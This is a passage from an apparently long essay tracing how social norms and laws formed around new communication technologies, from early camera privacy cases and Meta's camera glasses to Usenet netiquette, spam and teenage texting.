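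A parent who buys a child a camera doesn't think of it as a "deadly little box". Children who grew up with one learned that people photograph each other on the beach and that a good sport smiles. The advertisements are evidence of what the company wanted people to find normal, and the sales figures suggest that many did. It is harder to say how much the advertising caused this, because each family with a camera also made the next one less remarkable. Either way, the descriptive norm had changed a great deal since 1888, but nobody had settled what a photographer owed to a stranger.

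### Warren and Brandeis

The legal argument began with a gap in contract law. In the English case of Pollard v. Photographic Co. (1888), a photographer had sold extra copies of a customer's portrait, which ended up as Christmas cards. The court stopped him, holding that by taking her order he had implicitly promised to use the negative only for her copies. When the judge asked what would happen if the photographer had taken the picture "on the sly", her lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to rely on.

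In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), Samuel Warren and the future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, both Boston lawyers, argued that cameras had made this gap intolerable. When a portrait required a sitting, they wrote, a prudent person could rely on the law of contract or trust for protection. Now that anyone could take a picture secretly, the law needed a rule that bound strangers.

Warren and Brandeis argued for a right to privacy by analogy with unpublished writing. Courts had long stopped people from publishing other people's letters and diaries, usually on the ground that these were property. Warren and Brandeis gave the example of a man who notes in his diary that he and his wife ate apart one evening. Nobody who gets hold of the diary may publish that fact, even in other words. The note has no literary merit and the man has no wish to sell it, so they concluded that the law must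 be protecting his power to decide whether others learn of it. They called the principle behind this "an inviolate personality" and argued that it also covers pictures of his face.

The right that Warren and Brandeis proposed did not cover matters of public interest or anything a person had already made public, and it probably gave no remedy for spoken gossip. Neither accuracy nor good intentions would excuse a publisher. Most importantly for the Kodak, the right applied to publishing photographs and would not have stopped anyone from taking them. Warren and Brandeis also accepted that the law could reach only flagrant indecency and perhaps should not try to reach every lapse of taste.

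The photographic cases cited in "The Right to Privacy" did not involve amateurs either. Besides Pollard, the article cites the case of the actress Marion Manola, which appears in *Footnotes for "The Right to Privacy"*. In 1890 the manager of her own theatre company and a photographer took a flashlight picture of her from a box at the Broadway Theatre while she was performing in tights. She obtained a temporary order against its use, and nobody turned up to oppose her. The men in both cases were in business. Amateur snapshots gave the article its urgency, but the lawsuits and the law that followed arose from commercial uses of photographs.

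### The flour advertisement

Abigail Roberson was a teenager in Rochester, New York, where Eastman made his cameras. She found her face on an advertisement for Franklin Mills flour, under the words "Flour of the Family". The company had circulated about 25,000 copies, and many hung in shops, warehouses and saloons. People who knew her jeered. She fell ill and took to her bed. She sued for $15,000 and a court order to stop the advertisement.

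Two lower courts thought Roberson had a case, but New York's highest court disagreed by four votes to three. Writing for the majority in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*, Parker (1902) said that no court or legal authority seemed to have mentioned a right of privacy before about 1890, and that the older decisions Warren and Brandeis relied on were all based on property or a breach of trust. He also feared that a court that protected Roberson's face on a flour poster would have to protect faces in newspapers as well, and then hear complaints about unkind remarks and spoken insults. He added that the portrait was a good one and that others would have taken its selection as a compliment.

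Parker suggested that the legislature could instead forbid the use of a person's picture in advertising without consent. The rule would stop there, because a legislature, unlike a court reasoning from principle, may draw an arbitrary line.

In dissent, Judge Gray drew nearly the same line on principle. Gray called taking someone's picture against their will "a species of aggression", but one that nobody could now prevent. Gray saw commercial use of the picture differently, and thought it might hurt more than a physical assault. The two sides of the court largely agreed on what conduct could be restricted, but disagreed about who had the power to restrict it.

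Newspapers attacked the decision, and at its next session, in 1903, the New York legislature followed Parker's suggestion and prohibited using a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The law is still in force as sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), and New York's courts still recognise no wider right of privacy.

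Outrage alone doesn't explain the result. In March 1888, after advertisers had put the face of Frances Cleveland, the president's wife, on products from cosmetics to ashtrays, Congress considered a "Bill to Protect Ladies" that would have covered only women related or married to American citizens. It failed. By 1903 there was a sympathetic victim, a court that had named the remedy, and a rule that honest advertisers could follow by getting a signature. The rule was also easy to enforce, because an advertiser who broke it had to publish the evidence, just as a caller who swore at an operator revealed his own offense.

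### Georgia's wider right

Paolo Pavesich, an artist in Atlanta, found his portrait in a newspaper advertisement for life insurance. It appeared beside a picture of a shabby, sickly man who had not bought a policy, and a caption had Pavesich praising his own policy, though he did not have one. An agent of the insurance company had got the negative from a photographer, and Pavesich sued the company, the agent and the photographer for $25,000.

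In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled unanimously for Pavesich, expressly rejecting Parker's reasoning and adopting Gray's. The court granted that no earlier decision had recognised a right of privacy, but held that an old principle could still cover a new situation, and it based the right on personal liberty. It reasoned that if people are free to appear in public when they choose, they must also be free to withdraw. As support, the judges cited the old offence of eavesdropping under a neighbour's windows and a Roman law rule against following an honest woman in the street.

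The decision dealt with a problem that had also troubled Notman's clients. The court said that consent for one purpose is not consent for every purpose, so a person who lets a photographer take a portrait has not agreed to let it be used to sell insurance.

Most other states eventually followed Georgia. Judges can extend a right based on a principle to new cases in a way they can't with New York's statute. But the Georgia ruling, like the statute, concerned advertising, and the judges stated explicitly that privacy must give way to freedom of the press.

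### What the law left to manners

New York's 1903 law did not prohibit photographing a stranger in the street and keeping the picture. While running for president in 1904, Parker told the Associated Press that he reserved the right to put his hands in his pockets without fear of "some fellow with a camera". Roberson replied publicly that his own judgment had established that he had no such right.

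Her answer would still be correct. The photographer Jeff Mermelstein spent three years photographing the text messages on strangers' phones around New York City, some about sex and illness, and made a book of them (Fordham IPLJ, 2020). On the city's subway, a stranger filmed a woman named Lilly Simon and posted the video on TikTok, suggesting that the tumours on her skin, which come from a genetic condition, were monkeypox. Simon had to post a reply to defend herself. The video came down after it had spread widely, though it isn't clear who removed it.

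German law gives people who are filmed more legal recourse. A man who became famous online as "Technoviking" after being filmed dancing at a Berlin street parade sued the filmmaker. A court ordered the filmmaker to hand over what he had earned from the video, but the man's exposure was harder to remedy.

### A shutter sound in Japan

Camera phones revived the complaint of the 1880s, because a person pointing a phone might be taking a photo or just reading a message. In Japan, where camera phones went on general sale in 2000, some men used them to photograph under women's skirts on trains and escalators. Phone companies and manufacturers responded by making phones sold in Japan play a shutter sound that the owner can't switch off. No statute requires this rule. The companies adopted it voluntarily and have kept it for more than twenty years.

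The shutter sound uses design to address a problem that manners had failed to solve. It helps because it reaches people who are looking the other way and bystanders who may intervene. But it plays only after the picture has been taken, silent camera apps get around it, and phones bought abroad often lack it. In 2023 Japan's parliament made secret sexual photography a national crime, presumably in part because the sound had not been enough.

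### Google Glass

Google Glass was a spectacle frame with a small screen above one eye and a camera beside it. Google began supplying it to selected American buyers in 2013, at $1,500. A Seattle bar announced a ban before the first buyers had received theirs, and people soon called wearers "Glassholes". In February 2014 Google issued advice that used the insult itself, told wearers not to be "creepy or rude", and asked them to get permission before taking pictures. Bell had given telephone users similar etiquette lessons, but its customers were not already being mocked.

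Glass had no recording light. Google argued that people nearby would notice someone taking a picture, because the screen lit up and the wearer had to speak or touch the frame. In December 2013, it released an update that let wearers take a picture by winking. Google ended sales to the public in January 2015.

Informal sanctions such as ridicule must have hurt Glass, but it was also expensive, odd-looking and not very useful, so it might have failed even among people who never minded the camera. A cheaper product that looked like ordinary glasses and did more would test whether those flaws explain Glass's failure.

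### Camera glasses with an AI assistant

Meta, the owner of Facebook, now sells such a product. It developed the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the maker of Ray-Ban, and they contain a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. In *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) notes that the industry spent a decade failing to sell smart glasses before these became popular.

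Meta sold about 7 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *England and Wales Courts Ban Meta Smart Glasses Over Recording Risks*. Growth may have slowed since. Worldwide shipments of AI glasses rose 263% in the first half of 2026, according to a figure from the market research firm Counterpoint cited in a paid advertisement, *263 Prozent mehr KI-Brillen* (2026). In October EssilorLuxottica reported that its revenue from wearable devices, which include hearing glasses, rose only 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). trend's *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (2026) reports that sales of the Meta glasses slowed after a strong start to the year. Privacy worries are one of several possible causes, but neither the EconoTimes article nor the trend article shows that they reduced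 sales.

The new camera glasses have also attracted an insult. In Britain people call them "pervert glasses", and pubs, restaurants and theatres have banned them. More than 70 people are suing Meta over intimate and sensitive images, according to The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026). Some of them bought the glasses and others were recorded by them, so at least some wearers believe the product exposed them too. No court has tested these claims yet.

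Courts have acted fastest, banning camera glasses from their own buildings. Philadelphia's courts announced a ban in March 2026, after courts in Hawaii, Wisconsin and North Carolina had done so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that anyone who tried to bring the glasses in could face arrest and a charge of criminal contempt. On 20 July New York went further and barred them from all 1,240 of its state and local courts. The rule covers prescription frames and applies to lawyers and court staff, and visitors must hand their glasses to an officer (Constantin, 2026, *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*). The court administration said it wanted to stop secret recording (Andrus, 2026, *New York State Court System Bans Wearing Smart Glasses in Court Buildings*). The courts of England and Wales have also banned the glasses.

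These bans do not form a single norm. Constantin (2026), in *Meta smart glasses*, points out that cinemas, American schools and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, restrict the glasses for unrelated reasons. The cinema rule dates from 2014, when cinemas worried that people would use Google Glass to pirate films. Courts already forbade recording, so they were extending an old rule to a device that is hard to recognise as a recorder. Only the pubs and restaurants were deciding a new question, whether customers may wear a camera in company.

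### Whether a light is enough

Meta's response to these concerns is a small light on the frame that comes on during recording. According to LexisNexis (2026), a Meta spokesman told Wired that the light makes recording "unequivocally clear" and that the company's terms of service make users responsible for behaving lawfully and respectfully. Wired replied that many online guides explain how to record with the light covered. Meta has since changed the glasses so that the camera shuts down if someone tampers with the light.

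The recording light on camera glasses protects people only if they see it, know what it means, and still have time to turn away or object. Reyes, a California legislator who wants to outlaw secret recording through glasses, argues that many people do not know the product exists, in which case they would not know what a white dot on a stranger's frame means. People understand a raised phone because raising it is part of filming, but glasses need no such gesture. McCreary, a critic, makes a similar point in UC Today, saying that protecting the light from tampering does nothing for the person being filmed, "who still gets nothing more than a blink". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has recommended clearer indicators.

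A brighter light would help with honest wearers, who are probably most of them. It would give people nearby a reason to say "please don't", and give the wearer a reason to expect it. Marx's principle that nobody should record without the other party's knowledge and consent could survive on that footing, much as the rule against reading a neighbour's screen does, without perfect compliance. (AI note-takers in online meetings pose the same problem, except that the notice appears on a screen.)

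The harder problem is whether people trust the recording light when it is off. If they believe that a determined wearer can get around it, they have good reason to treat every pair of the glasses as recording. Honest wearers then face the same suspicion as dishonest ones, as they did with Google Glass, and have little to gain by behaving well. Meta's tamper detection matters, whatever its other limits, because it gives people a reason to trust the light, provided that it works and that they hear about it.

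Where a mistake about whether the glasses are recording could do serious harm, institutions have stopped relying on the recording light and banned the glasses. An officer at a courthouse door can check whether anyone is bringing in a pair. A ban is much less practical in a pub, where people may not recognize the glasses. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) opens with the question of whether readers could tell that somebody nearby was wearing a pair. Bans are also hard on people who need their lenses to see. Even DEF CON, a hackers' conference, reportedly banned the glasses in 2026 without exceptions and reminded visitors with prescriptions to pack another pair.

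None of this helps on a street, where nobody controls entry and the 1903 law does not apply. The light on the glasses is almost the only notice people get there. Meta has been testing "super-sensing" glasses that would stay on continuously with the light off. If it sells them in that form, even wearers who follow every instruction will give no sign that their glasses are on.

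## Email and Usenet: written etiquette and the failure to stop spam

Unlike wearing a camera in the street, sending email required someone's permission for roughly its first twenty years. Email developed on ARPANET, a network funded by the US Department of Defense that linked universities, research centres and a few companies. People got their accounts through an employer or a university, which could also take them away. According to Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire's *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication* (1984), the Defense Communications Agency, which managed the network, screened its bulletin boards every few days to remove messages in bad taste.

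Usenet, which began in 1980, was a looser arrangement of discussion groups, called newsgroups, on subjects from physics to films. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) explains that it was decentralized. Each participating computer kept its own copies of the messages and passed new ones on to others. But somebody at a university or company ran each computer and could close a user's account. Most early users were researchers, students or engineers who expected to meet one another again.

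Such communities could enforce manners, but at first they had few. Kiesler and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described people posting private messages on public boards and mixing the language of the ballfield with that of the boardroom. One company president in Pittsburgh emailed subordinates in Singapore at dinnertime to ask for quarterly projections by breakfast.

### A way to mark a joke

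In September 1982, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon debated how to show that a message was a joke. *"Joke" Conversation Thread in which the :-) Was Invented* reproduces almost the whole discussion. Mike Jones, who worked at the university at the time, began looking for the lost messages in 2002, and Jeff Baird, of its computing facilities staff, found them on an old backup tape.

The argument over how to mark jokes started with a puzzle about a candle and a drop of mercury in a falling lift. Somebody replied with a joke notice headed "WARNING!", which said that a physics experiment had contaminated one of the building's lifts with mercury. Some readers believed it. Neil Swartz, who had set the puzzle, suggested putting a star in the subject line of any joke. Within hours colleagues had proposed a percent sign, an ampersand ("the funniest character on the keyboard") and {#}, meant to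 look like teeth between two lips. Two days later Scott Fahlman proposed :-) and told people to read it sideways. He added that, since most of the messages were jokes, it might be easier to mark the serious ones, with :-(.

The joke marker solved a practical problem. Fahlman later explained on Carnegie Mellon University's website that a few readers would miss the sarcasm in a message and each would post a long diatribe in reply, and these replies buried the original discussion. Any agreed symbol could have prevented this, as any greeting can open a telephone call, but some symbols were better than others. Rhizome points out in an essay on the thread that people could vary Fahlman's face by changing its mouth, whereas {#} left little to change. Within two days of his message, colleagues were also using :-|.

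Other people settled the meaning of the symbols Fahlman chose. Within about a month, :-( had stopped meaning "this is not a joke", and a message on a Rutgers University board explained that anyone who received it should "be prepared for trouble".

Timing and place probably mattered too. In April 1979 Kevin McKenzie had suggested -) on an ARPANET mailing list to show that a remark was tongue-in-cheek. Jerz (2007), an English professor who has traced the smiley's history, reports that the idea failed to catch on, and his preliminary search of the list's archive found no uses of the symbol. McKenzie's marker was nearly the same as Fahlman's, so its design can't fully explain why it failed, but Fahlman's readers worked in the same department and had just had a false alarm about mercury.

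In 1993 the novelist Neal Stephenson criticized smileys in the New Republic, saying that people had written for thousands of years without them. His criticism made no difference, and he withdrew it ten years later.

### Netiquette in writing

Users called the manners of the network "netiquette" and passed them on through guides, rebukes and lists of common questions. *Netiquette Guidelines* (Hambridge, 1995), also known as RFC 1855, is the best-known attempt to collect them. Sally Hambridge worked at Intel and led Responsible Use of the Network, a volunteer group within the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Her guidelines look official because they appear in the same series as those standards, called "Request for Comments" (RFC). But according to the first page, they are not a standard of any kind, and organizations may take and adapt them.

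Many of the rules came from practical needs. Usenet messages travelled from computer to computer by different routes, so a reader could receive a reply before the message it answered. Replies therefore had to quote enough of the original to make sense, but not all of it, because many recipients paid for their connection by the minute. A message of more than 100 lines needed the word "Long" in its subject line. Anyone giving away the plot of a book or film had to put "Spoilers" there, and could also scramble the text by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that people would read it only if they chose to unscramble it.

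Other rules came from older media or from engineering. Hambridge warned that "UPPER CASE LOOKS AS IF YOU'RE SHOUTING", which treats typing as a kind of speech. On privacy, she compared email to a postcard. The same comparison had been rejected in the argument over telephone calls, but it fairly described unencrypted mail, which the administrators of several computers might be able to read. Her rule for keeping one's temper, to be "conservative in what you send and liberal in what you receive", adapts a principle that programmers used to make different computers work together.

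Hambridge wrote for people she called "Newbies", who had not grown up with the network as earlier users had. She advised them to read a mailing list or newsgroup for one to two months before posting. Much of her advice was to learn each group's own rules, since they differed. Houser (1996), in *RFC 1855 is a great base netiquette policy for your agency*, recommended the guidelines to US government offices as a starting point for their own policies. He had volunteered in Hambridge's group, so he was partly recommending his own work.

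Hambridge had no power to punish anyone and relied on the people who ran each computer to do it. Senders of chain letters would lose their network privileges, and posting an advertisement to every newsgroup would "pretty much guarantee your loss of connectivity". Other users punished lesser offences with rebukes, which were often rude.

Thirty years later people still read capitals as shouting and label spoilers. Hambridge also called it "extremely bad form" to include the whole earlier message in a reply, but people follow that rule much less, because most email programs copy the message in automatically and few people will delete text by hand to satisfy a rule.

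### Rudeness and missing cues

Hambridge also told users not to send heated messages, known as "flames". Psychologists had already been studying whether computers made people ruder. Kiesler and colleagues asked groups of three students to agree on how much risk somebody should take in a difficult choice. Each group did this once face to face, once by computer under their own names and once by computer anonymously. The researchers then counted swearing, insults, name-calling and other hostile remarks in the transcripts.

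When the groups talked by computer, they made more hostile remarks, took longer to agree and moved further from their original opinions, but members shared the talking more evenly. In a second experiment the software made people take turns, which they disliked and which didn't bring order to the discussion. A third experiment used email, which gave people time to think. The results were much the same, though the live computer discussions were somewhat more hostile.

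Kiesler and colleagues considered several explanations. People may have become frustrated because they couldn't see whether anybody understood them. A group without a visible leader may have ignored the usual rules of discussion. Or people may have forgotten they were dealing with other people, since a screen shows no faces and email had no agreed etiquette. The researchers said they could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

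The idea that missing social cues were to blame nevertheless became influential, helped by Sproull and Kiesler's *Reducing Social Context Cues* (1986), which used questionnaires and messages from all levels of a large American company. Employees reported seeing flaming about 33 times a month in email and four times a month in conversation. These figures don't show that employees lost their tempers more often by email, because an angry email can go to fifty people, while a quarrel in an office usually reaches two or three.

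Taylor and MacDonald criticized the early experiments for using people who were not used to email and for setting very narrow tasks. The first complaint is only partly fair, because Kiesler and colleagues had compared experienced users with novices and found similar results. The shortness of the experiments is a more serious problem, because three people who meet for one task have no time to develop manners and little reason to do so. *Relational Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, 1995) gives time limits as one reason why some studies found hostility online and others found warm relationships.

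Postmes, Spears and Lea (2000), in *The formation of group norms in computer-mediated communication*, followed students who used email as part of a course and identified groups among them from the pattern of messages. Each group developed its own habits in what its members wrote about and how they wrote it, and members conformed more closely over time. When they wrote to people outside their group, they followed different norms.

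If missing cues alone produced rudeness, all the groups should have written in much the same way and should not have grown more distinctive over time. The study therefore weakens the claim that text makes people ignore norms. It doesn't overturn the finding that strangers put together for an hour are ruder by computer, which may well be true. Because the study wasn't an experiment and students chose whom to write to, people with similar styles may have found one another, although this wouldn't easily explain why conformity increased.

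In experiments reported in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Postmes, Spears and colleagues, 2001), anonymity made people follow their group more closely, apparently because they thought of themselves as members and had no individual faces to distract them. The researchers prompted some groups to think about efficiency and others to think about helping people, then gave them a problem to solve together by computer. Anonymous groups produced solutions that matched the prompt, but groups whose members could identify one another did not. In the second study, people who had received no prompt picked up the behaviour from those who had, but only when everyone was anonymous.

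A group that habitually insults people may become more insulting the more its members identify with it. *The effects of asynchronous computer-mediated group interaction on group processes*, a study of two-week email discussions, found more uninhibited behaviour in groups whose members were identifiable. Flaming can be a local custom, and a newcomer who flames may be following it.

### The first mass mailing

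In the students' email, group norms applied only within the group, and advertisers would later come from outside it. The first advertiser to annoy the whole network was still something of an insider. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, who worked in marketing at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), invited ARPANET users on the West Coast to two demonstrations of a new machine. The Columbia Journalism Review's *And that's the way it was* (2013) counts 393 recipients.

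Thuerk had typed in so many addresses that they overflowed into the message, which was entirely in capitals. An official at the Defense Communications Agency called the message "a flagrant violation" of the rule that ARPANET was for government business, according to Slashdot's *39 Years Ago The World's First Spam Was Sent* (2017). One recipient said it had shut down his system. Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur, collected the responses in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, and not all were hostile. The programmer Richard Stallman first wrote that he wouldn't have minded an announcement of this kind, then saw the length of the address list and took it back.

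The network's administrators reprimanded Thuerk, but the mailing made money for DEC. Westport Tech Museum's *Today in Tech History (May 3, 1978)* puts the resulting sales at $12 million, though it gives no source. Even a fraction of that would have paid for the mailing many times over.

Advertising on a much larger scale did not arrive until 1994. In *Free Speech and ARPAnet* (2015), the network engineer Craig Partridge recalled a company representative who was reprimanded for mailing out a product list in 1984. He remembered it because reprimands were rare, but when another engineer asked whether this was the DEC case, he was no longer sure. If such cases were so rare that people confused them, the rule against advertising was working well. But the rule had official support as well as disapproval behind it. ARPANET was for government business, and the National Science Foundation, which funded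 the main American network after it, also restricted commercial use. Companies selling to researchers also risked losing customers.

### The September that never ended

Each September, new university students got accounts and began posting to Usenet. They asked questions that others had already answered, sent "me too" messages and posted in the wrong newsgroups. Regular users corrected them, sometimes kindly, and by October most had learned the customs or lost interest. In 1993 the online service AOL, which had several hundred thousand subscribers, began to give its customers access to Usenet. New people now arrived every month, and regulars called the period "the September that never ended".

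The change in numbers could make the old method of teaching fail even if every newcomer meant well. Suppose a newsgroup has 200 regulars and 20 newcomers, who all post equally often. A newcomer sees about ten messages by regulars for every one by another beginner, and can learn the rules just by reading. If 600 newcomers arrive, they write three-quarters of what everyone reads, and their behaviour becomes the descriptive norm. There are also three newcomers for each regular to correct, when before there was one for every ten regulars.

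Nobody measured the decline, and the story comes from the regulars, who tended to blame AOL users. Some of what they called ignorance was probably a different idea of what the newsgroups were for. Two years later, Hambridge published guidelines meant to teach in writing what the regulars could no longer teach newcomers one at a time. Her advice to read for a month or two before posting would have helped, but only newcomers who found the document would see it, and they were presumably the more considerate ones already.

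### The green card advertisement

On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married lawyers in Phoenix, Arizona, advertised their services on Usenet to people hoping to win US green cards (residence permits) in a government lottery. Entrants only had to send a postcard with their name and address, according to a Wired article quoted in *30th anniversary of spam* (Greenspun, 2024). The lawyers charged to send it for them.

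Canter and Siegel hired a programmer, who wrote a script that posted the advertisement to about 5,500 newsgroups, including one for Macintosh enthusiasts and one for people in Ottawa. This took about 90 minutes, according to *This Day in History* (2012) on the popular history site Today I Found Out. Usenet let senders "cross-post" one message to several groups, and readers' software usually showed such a message only once. Canter and Siegel instead posted thousands of separate copies, so people who read ten newsgroups saw the advertisement again in each one.

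People already called this "spam", after a Monty Python sketch in which the word drowns out all conversation. The previous year a Usenet administrator had accidentally posted about 200 messages to one newsgroup, and readers had used the word to make fun of him. He was embarrassed. Canter and Siegel had posted deliberately and annoyed far more people.

Techdirt's *Talking With The Inventor Of Spam* (2002) describes an immediate backlash. Complaints flooded the lawyers' internet provider until its computers crashed, and the provider closed their account. A Norwegian programmer wrote software that automatically deleted the lawyers' messages from Usenet. This was the strongest informal sanction the network could produce, and it did not work. A newspaper at the time reported that Canter was so pleased with the response that he planned a book on how to advertise on the internet. The couple claimed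 to have made about $100,000, and in 2002 Canter still called the method effective.

Ridicule works on people who care what the mockers think. Canter and Siegel wanted clients, most of whom were not Usenet regulars, and the publicity brought their names to more potential clients. According to Today I Found Out, they also had a disciplinary record as lawyers and the immigration lawyers' association had already thrown them out, so they had little professional reputation to protect. Tennessee, which had power over Canter's livelihood as a lawyer, eventually disbarred him in 1997, partly over his advertising.

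Usenet's volunteers had to decide when deleting other people's messages was legitimate. Hambridge's guidelines forbade users to do it. Administrators who dealt with spam settled on a measure called the Breidbart Index, which adds up the square roots of the number of newsgroups each copy of a message went to. One message cross-posted to 25 newsgroups scores 5. Twenty separate copies, each sent to one newsgroup, score 20, and at 20 or more within 45 days volunteers could delete all the copies. Canter and Siegel's advertisement would have scored in the thousands. The index did not depend on a message's content, so volunteers could apply the same rule to an advertisement and a religious warning without having to agree about either.

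### What a million messages cost

Paper advertising is limited because each copy costs the sender money. With email, Hambridge wrote, the sender and recipient each pay about half the cost of delivery, which was "a fundamental economic reason" why unsolicited advertising was unwelcome. Marx saw the same change in 1994. Telephone sellers used to have to dial every number, but automatic dialling and email could reach an enormous number of people with very little effort.

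A mailing breaks even when the share of recipients who buy equals the cost of one message divided by the profit on one sale. If a letter costs 30 cents to print and post, and each sale makes a $30 profit, one recipient in 100 has to buy. If a million emails cost $10 to send, one buyer in three million is enough. An email sender therefore has an incentive to add more recipients instead of choosing them carefully.

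Now suppose each of a million people takes two seconds to delete the message. Together they lose more than 550 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's full-time work, so that somebody can make $20. Their annoyance costs the sender nothing. An angry reply may even help, by confirming that the address works. (Open-source projects that receive floods of AI-generated contributions have a similar problem, since reading them takes far longer than producing them.)

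Response rates to spam were extremely low. In 2008 computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and San Diego campuses infiltrated a network of hijacked home computers that was sending spam. They altered some of the messages so that the links led to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy, and counted the visitors who tried to pay. Nearly 350 million messages produced 28 attempted purchases, about one for every twelve million messages, worth about $2,700 in total. Hiring somebody to send that many messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate, so the business made sense only for people who controlled the hijacked computers.

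The rules that lasted covered behavior such as typing in capitals on a mailing list, where people gain nothing by breaking the rule and will meet the same readers next week. Spam is different because spammers make money and never meet their readers. Thuerk falls in between. He gained from his mailing, but he was writing to his own customers on a network whose managers could punish his company, which was apparently enough to keep the mailing an isolated case for sixteen years.

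### Filters and the law of 2003

Administrators first tried refusing mail from computers known to send spam, and they shared lists of those computers. Spammers moved to other computers. From about 2002, many filters instead learned from examples, by counting how often each word appeared in a person's spam and in their wanted mail. If "mortgage" appears in 20% of the spam and 1% of the wanted mail, and the person gets equal amounts of both, the odds are 20 to 1 that a message containing it is spam. A second word with the same record raises the odds to 400 to 1 if the two words appear independently, which is only roughly true. A word found mostly in wanted mail, such as a colleague's name, lowers the odds.

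Filters work even if spammers feel no shame. They also make spam less profitable. If a filter stops 99 messages in 100, a spammer who used to find one buyer for every three million messages must now find that buyer among the 30,000 people who see one. But spammers could respond by sending a hundred times as many messages, and many did send more, so the network could carry more spam than ever while recipients' inboxes stayed clean. The Computer History Museum's undated *What Happened on May 3rd* says that spam accounts for up to 90% of all email.

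Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. It allowed unsolicited advertising by email as long as senders used honest subject lines and return addresses, included a postal address, let people opt out, and stopped writing to those who did within ten business days. The European Union had instead required companies to get permission before sending advertising to individuals. California had passed a law similar to the European one, but the federal act overrode it before it took effect.

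The American law changed how ordinary businesses behave. A company with a name and an address can be fined, and people now expect an unsubscribe link at the bottom of its emails. Criminal spammers ignored the law, and the volume of spam kept rising for several years. Advertisers who broke New York's 1903 portrait law could be identified from their advertisements, but spammers forge the sender's address and may live in another country. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, decided against creating a do-not-email list like the one for telephone sales, because spammers could use it as a list of working addresses.

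Most people now depend on filters run by a few large email providers, which adjust them constantly and don't publish exactly how they work. The filters let some spam through and block some legitimate mail. A message from a small business or a stranger with an honest question can end up in a spam folder without either person knowing, and a sender who gets no reply can't tell whether the recipient is being rude or never saw the message.

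## Teenagers, text messages and privacy online

Engineers and researchers worked out the early manners of email and taught them to newcomers, but teenagers took up text messages before anyone had worked out manners for them. European mobile networks had carried short messages since the early 1990s, but they treated the service as a use for spare capacity, and few customers used it. Finnish teenagers went from sending few messages to texting more than they called within a few months in 1998. People in Britain sent 90 million messages in August 1999 and 560 million a year later.

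Adults often could not follow what teenagers were writing. *Mobile Messages* (2003), a Finnish book, calls teenagers' communication an "impenetrable forest to adults". Many British commentators worried about the spelling. *Generation Txt?*, a linguistic study of young people's messages, uses a line from the radio journalist John Humphrys as a heading: "Hell is other people talking webspeak on mobile phones." Meanwhile, teenagers were working out rules for how soon to reply, when to warn someone before calling and who could look at whose phone.

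### Why teenagers texted first

In *y do tngrs luv 2 txt msg?*, Grinter and Eldridge (2001), two researchers at Xerox, asked five girls and five boys aged 15 and 16, from a well-off area near Cambridge, England, to log every message for a week, and then talked to them in two groups. The teenagers had guessed that they sent five to ten messages a day, but the logs averaged three. Two of the girls said that keeping a log had made them notice what they were spending.

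Most of the ten had prepaid phones and paid for their own use. A text cost about 10p, and the sender knew the price in advance. A call could last as long as the other person kept talking, and one boy reckoned that ringing a phone on another network cost about 40p.

Texting was also silent, so teenagers could do it in bed without waking the house, or on a bus without everyone hearing. And it let them avoid each other's parents, who might answer the family telephone. A Japanese schoolgirl told the anthropologist Mizuko Ito and Daisuke Okabe that she had stopped ringing boys at home after one boy's parent told her off for not being a proper girl.

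Ito and Okabe, in *Mobile Phones, Japanese Youth, and the Re-Placement of Social Contact*, think this last reason mattered most. Japanese homes were small, teenagers often shared a bedroom, and friends hardly ever visited each other. Adults controlled the home, the classroom and the train, so teenagers used messages to talk privately there. Ito and Okabe attribute teenagers' love of texting more to this lack of private space than to their age.

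Norwegian teenagers took to texting just as fast, though their country is less crowded. In November 1999 the phone company Telenor surveyed 1,006 people aged 13 to 20. *Norwegian teens, mobile telephony and SMS use in school* reports that about two-thirds had their own mobile, twice the share of a year earlier, and that those with access to one sent nearly four messages a day. Prepaid cards helped because parents did not have to fear a huge bill. An earlier Norwegian study, *We will be reached*, drew on interviews with 12 families and a national sample of 1,000 teenagers. It found that the owners were mostly boys, often with jobs. Girls had caught up by the end of 1999.

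Texting also changed what counted as rude. One of the British boys said you couldn't just ring someone and ask where they were, because you first had to ask how they were. A text message could hold only 160 characters, which gave everyone an excuse to skip the pleasantries.

### How soon to answer

Anthropologists have long described gifts as things people feel bound to accept and eventually return. In *Age-old practices in the 'New World'*, Taylor and Harper (2002) applied this idea to teenagers' phones after observing and interviewing pupils in an English sixth form, the last two years of school. A goodnight message contains no information the recipient needs, but it costs the sender money and shows that they were thinking of somebody. A person who never sends one back is being cold, like someone who accepts birthday presents but never gives any. In *The gift of the gab?*, Taylor and Harper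 (2003) used the same idea to explain why teenagers handed their phones round to friends in the same room.

The gift theory explains why an unanswered message can hurt even if it contained no question. But it is an interpretation of one group of pupils' behaviour, and it doesn't predict how long someone may take to reply. Ito and Okabe's research in Japan gives a specific time. They interviewed 24 students in 2000, and later asked 24 people aged 16 to 51, 13 of whom were at school or college, to write down everything they did with their phones for two days.

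These students expected a reply within about thirty minutes unless the other person had a good reason for the delay, such as being asleep. People who took an hour or more usually apologised. One student waited hours for a reply from a friend, who then said he hadn't noticed the message. The student thought this was a lie, but a perfectly acceptable one. Ito and Okabe write in *Technosocial Situations* that during a rapid exchange, a pause of more than ten or fifteen minutes called for an apology or some mention of an interruption.

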